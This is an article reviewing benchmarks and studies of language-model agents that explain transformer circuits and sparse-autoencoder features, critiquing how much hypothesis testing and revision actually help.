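Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where they attend and, separately, the weights that control what they copy. They used the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads.

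A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The table gives the scores for five of the six tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
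| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on two tasks and the one-shot system on three, but most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so this measure doesn't show an advantage for the agent either. It also has a different weakness. It assesses only how the heads are grouped, so a system could group them correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still get a high score.

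The swaps can be run as a batch because none of them depends on the result of another. The 18 heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit form 153 pairs, which makes 306 swaps on each of 40 prompts.

### A benchmark with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) reduced the problem of memorisation by using less familiar circuits with known answers. Its benchmark has 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. Earlier researchers had built these models by translating short programs into transformers, then retraining them so that the weights looked more natural but each component kept its role. The benchmark leaves out two models that do the indirect-object task, because agents might remember that circuit.

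At each position in a text, one of the programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the transformer, an MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), handles one component at a time:

1. Plan some observations, write code to inspect the component's activations or attention, and summarise the results.
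2. Propose a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. Design an intervention that tests the hypothesis, run it, and decide whether the result supports the hypothesis.
4. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 and take the refuted hypothesis into account.

The agent can try up to three hypotheses per component. After going through all the components, it describes each one, assigns it one of five role labels, and infers what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues also tested a version without steps 3 and 4, which keeps the first hypothesis for each component. Two language models scored the descriptions and inferred tasks, and the lower score counted.

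| Model | Correct role labels, full / no validation | Description score, full / no validation | Correct tasks, full / no validation | Code that ran, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% / 70% | 0.46 / 0.45 | 63% / 60% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% / 73% | 0.58 / 0.51 | 75% / 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% / 69% | 0.59 / 0.53 | 83% / 69% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% / 68% | 0.25 / 0.24 | 25% / 24% | 62% |

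Testing clearly helped Claude and Gemini. The gain for GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance, since its task score varied by about four points between repeated runs on part of the benchmark. Qwen hardly benefited.

Removing step 1 also reduced Claude's share of correct tasks by 18 percentage points and Gemini's by 10. The agent plans the observations in step 1 before it has seen any results for the component, so they depend much less on earlier results than the later tests do.

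The version without validation removes both the tests and the revisions, so it can't show how much revision contributes. In a better comparison, the agent would propose three hypotheses at the start, test them all in one batch, and keep the best. If it did as well as the full version, the benefit would come from testing rather than from revising.

### Failures in validation

Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed reasonable first hypotheses but had trouble testing them. In a sample of 17 components, the first hypothesis followed fully from the agent's own observations in 16 cases for each of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. These hypotheses could still be wrong.

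Two people also rated the planned tests from 0 to 2, although they agreed with each other less than they did on the final explanations. GPT-5.4's plans received the highest average rating, 1.71, but barely half of its code ran. Claude's plans averaged 1.24, and its code nearly always ran.

In one of the weaker plans, the agent would ablate the attention head that averages the marks for "x" and see whether the running share changed. This could show that the head matters, but not how it works. In its final description, one agent wrongly claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, when it attends evenly to all earlier positions.

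Failures like these are a reason to be careful with the claim that verification is the hard part. Coding errors and badly designed tests also don't show that verification has to be sequential. The agent could have planned from the start to check the attention pattern if it had thought of the alternative explanation.

The task scores may also overstate how well the agent understands the circuits, because it could name the right task from the examples it sees of each circuit's inputs and outputs. It is instructed to trust these examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

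Khan and colleagues saw this happen when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model. It named 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HyVE, but ran an intervention on only 15 of the circuits. For four circuits, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Barez and colleagues likewise note that an agent can rely entirely on a model's behaviour. They also note that activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, have not clearly improved agents' performance.

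### Revising the explanation of a single feature

Other agents explain single features rather than the components of a circuit. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the standard automatic method, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

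*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) added a loop to this method. The agent writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that shouldn't, measures the activations, and revises the explanation where it does badly. After up to four revisions, seven metrics determine which version is best.

One of the revised versions came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison favours the revisions, because one original competes with up to four of them. If all five versions were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are about the same as that, and GPT-4o mini's original explanations came first more often than they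 would by chance.

Revision did help in individual cases. The original explanation of one feature was that it responds to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the texts also had to be in informal French. The second revision of the explanation ranked highest, and the third and fourth did worse.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more convincing gain. Using GPT-5 for both methods, it compares single-pass explanations with those from an agent that starts with four hypotheses and tests them over several rounds. The comparison covers ten features from each of four layers in three models. One measure was whether a language model could use the explanation to write new text that activates the feature, and this score rose on average from 0.30 to 0.59. The other was how well the explanation predicted activations on other texts, and it rose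 only from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent tests its hypotheses by writing text that should activate the feature, so it refines its explanations on the task used in the first measure but not the one used in the second.

In one example, the single-pass explanation was that a feature responds to English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that the feature responded to neither, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". It needed an initial hypothesis to come up with these tests, but it could then have tested every common contraction in one batch.

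Neither study compares the agent with a system that runs the same number of tests in a single batch. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent made 13 calls to the language model per feature, while the one-shot method made one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from collecting more evidence rather than from running the tests in sequence.

### Agents with newer models

The newest results, from September 2026, come from a related task. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and decided when to stop. The score combines how strongly the feature responds to the concept, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and whether amplifying it brings the concept into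 the model's output.

| Agent's model | Searches for candidates | Tests of candidates | Went back to searching after a test | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 17% | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 62% | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 20% | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.2 | 13.5 | 88% | 59.6 |

The reference features that experts selected scored 85.6. Kimi K3 ranked first of ten agents with very few searches and tests, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the most and ranked sixth. This shows that a good choice of tests can make up for a short search, but not that extra rounds are useless, because the models differ in many other ways.

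When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature that represents cats, one candidate responded strongly to sentences about cats. The agent also tried "copycat" and "catalytic converter". Both activated the feature, so it was evidently detecting the letters "cat". The agent was less careful in some other searches. For Portuguese, it chose a feature that, in its own test, had responded more strongly to an English sentence than to a Portuguese one. Running more experiments wouldn't help an agent that misreads its results in this way.

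A long search can also produce little improvement. In *Pando* (2026), Claude Code worked for about 25 hours on improving another interpretability agent and tried 78 versions. The final version was only one or two percentage points more accurate than an agent using an existing attribution method, and most of that difference was within the margin of error.

### Components that depend on one another

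Haklay and colleagues' agent analyses each component independently, so all the components can be studied at the same time, although the rounds within each component have to run in order. At an average of 4.5 rounds each, 64 heads would take 288 rounds if studied one after another, but in parallel they would take only as long as the head that needs the most time.

This saves time but can miss interactions, such as those between main heads and their backups. A head that reads another head's output may also be hard to explain without knowing what the other head does. Haklay and colleagues' final grouping step can't correct such mistakes, because it uses the finished descriptions and runs no new experiments.

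HyVE differs slightly in that it goes through the components in turn and includes its earlier findings in the prompt. This may have helped in a test on Llama 3 8B, where Khan and colleagues asked it to explain ten components involved in adding three numbers. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE first proposed that head 1 in layer 16 is a main route for the third number. Removing the head didn't reduce accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis. HyVE then proposed that the head is a backup for two heads in layer 15. Removing all three together caused a further drop in accuracy, as the new hypothesis predicted.

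The agent needed the failed test to come up with the second hypothesis. But there were only ten components, so a researcher could have found the same effect by removing each of the 1,023 possible combinations in one batch. That would be impractical for the 64 heads in the boxes circuit.

Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had named the most tasks correctly on the benchmark. Gemini often inferred that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer.

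An agent can also search the whole model instead of starting from a list of components. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the conclusions and revises either the hypothesis or the experiment. In August 2026, the system ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and investigated how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. For example, a model might learn that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is really in New Jersey.

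In Pythia-1B, the system found one head that matters for reporting what James believes and three that matter for reporting the truth. Removing the one head reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34%. Removing the other three reduced accuracy on questions about the truth from 78% to 21%, but raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. The two groups therefore seem to compete. An agent could easily miss this if it studied each head only on the task it helps with.
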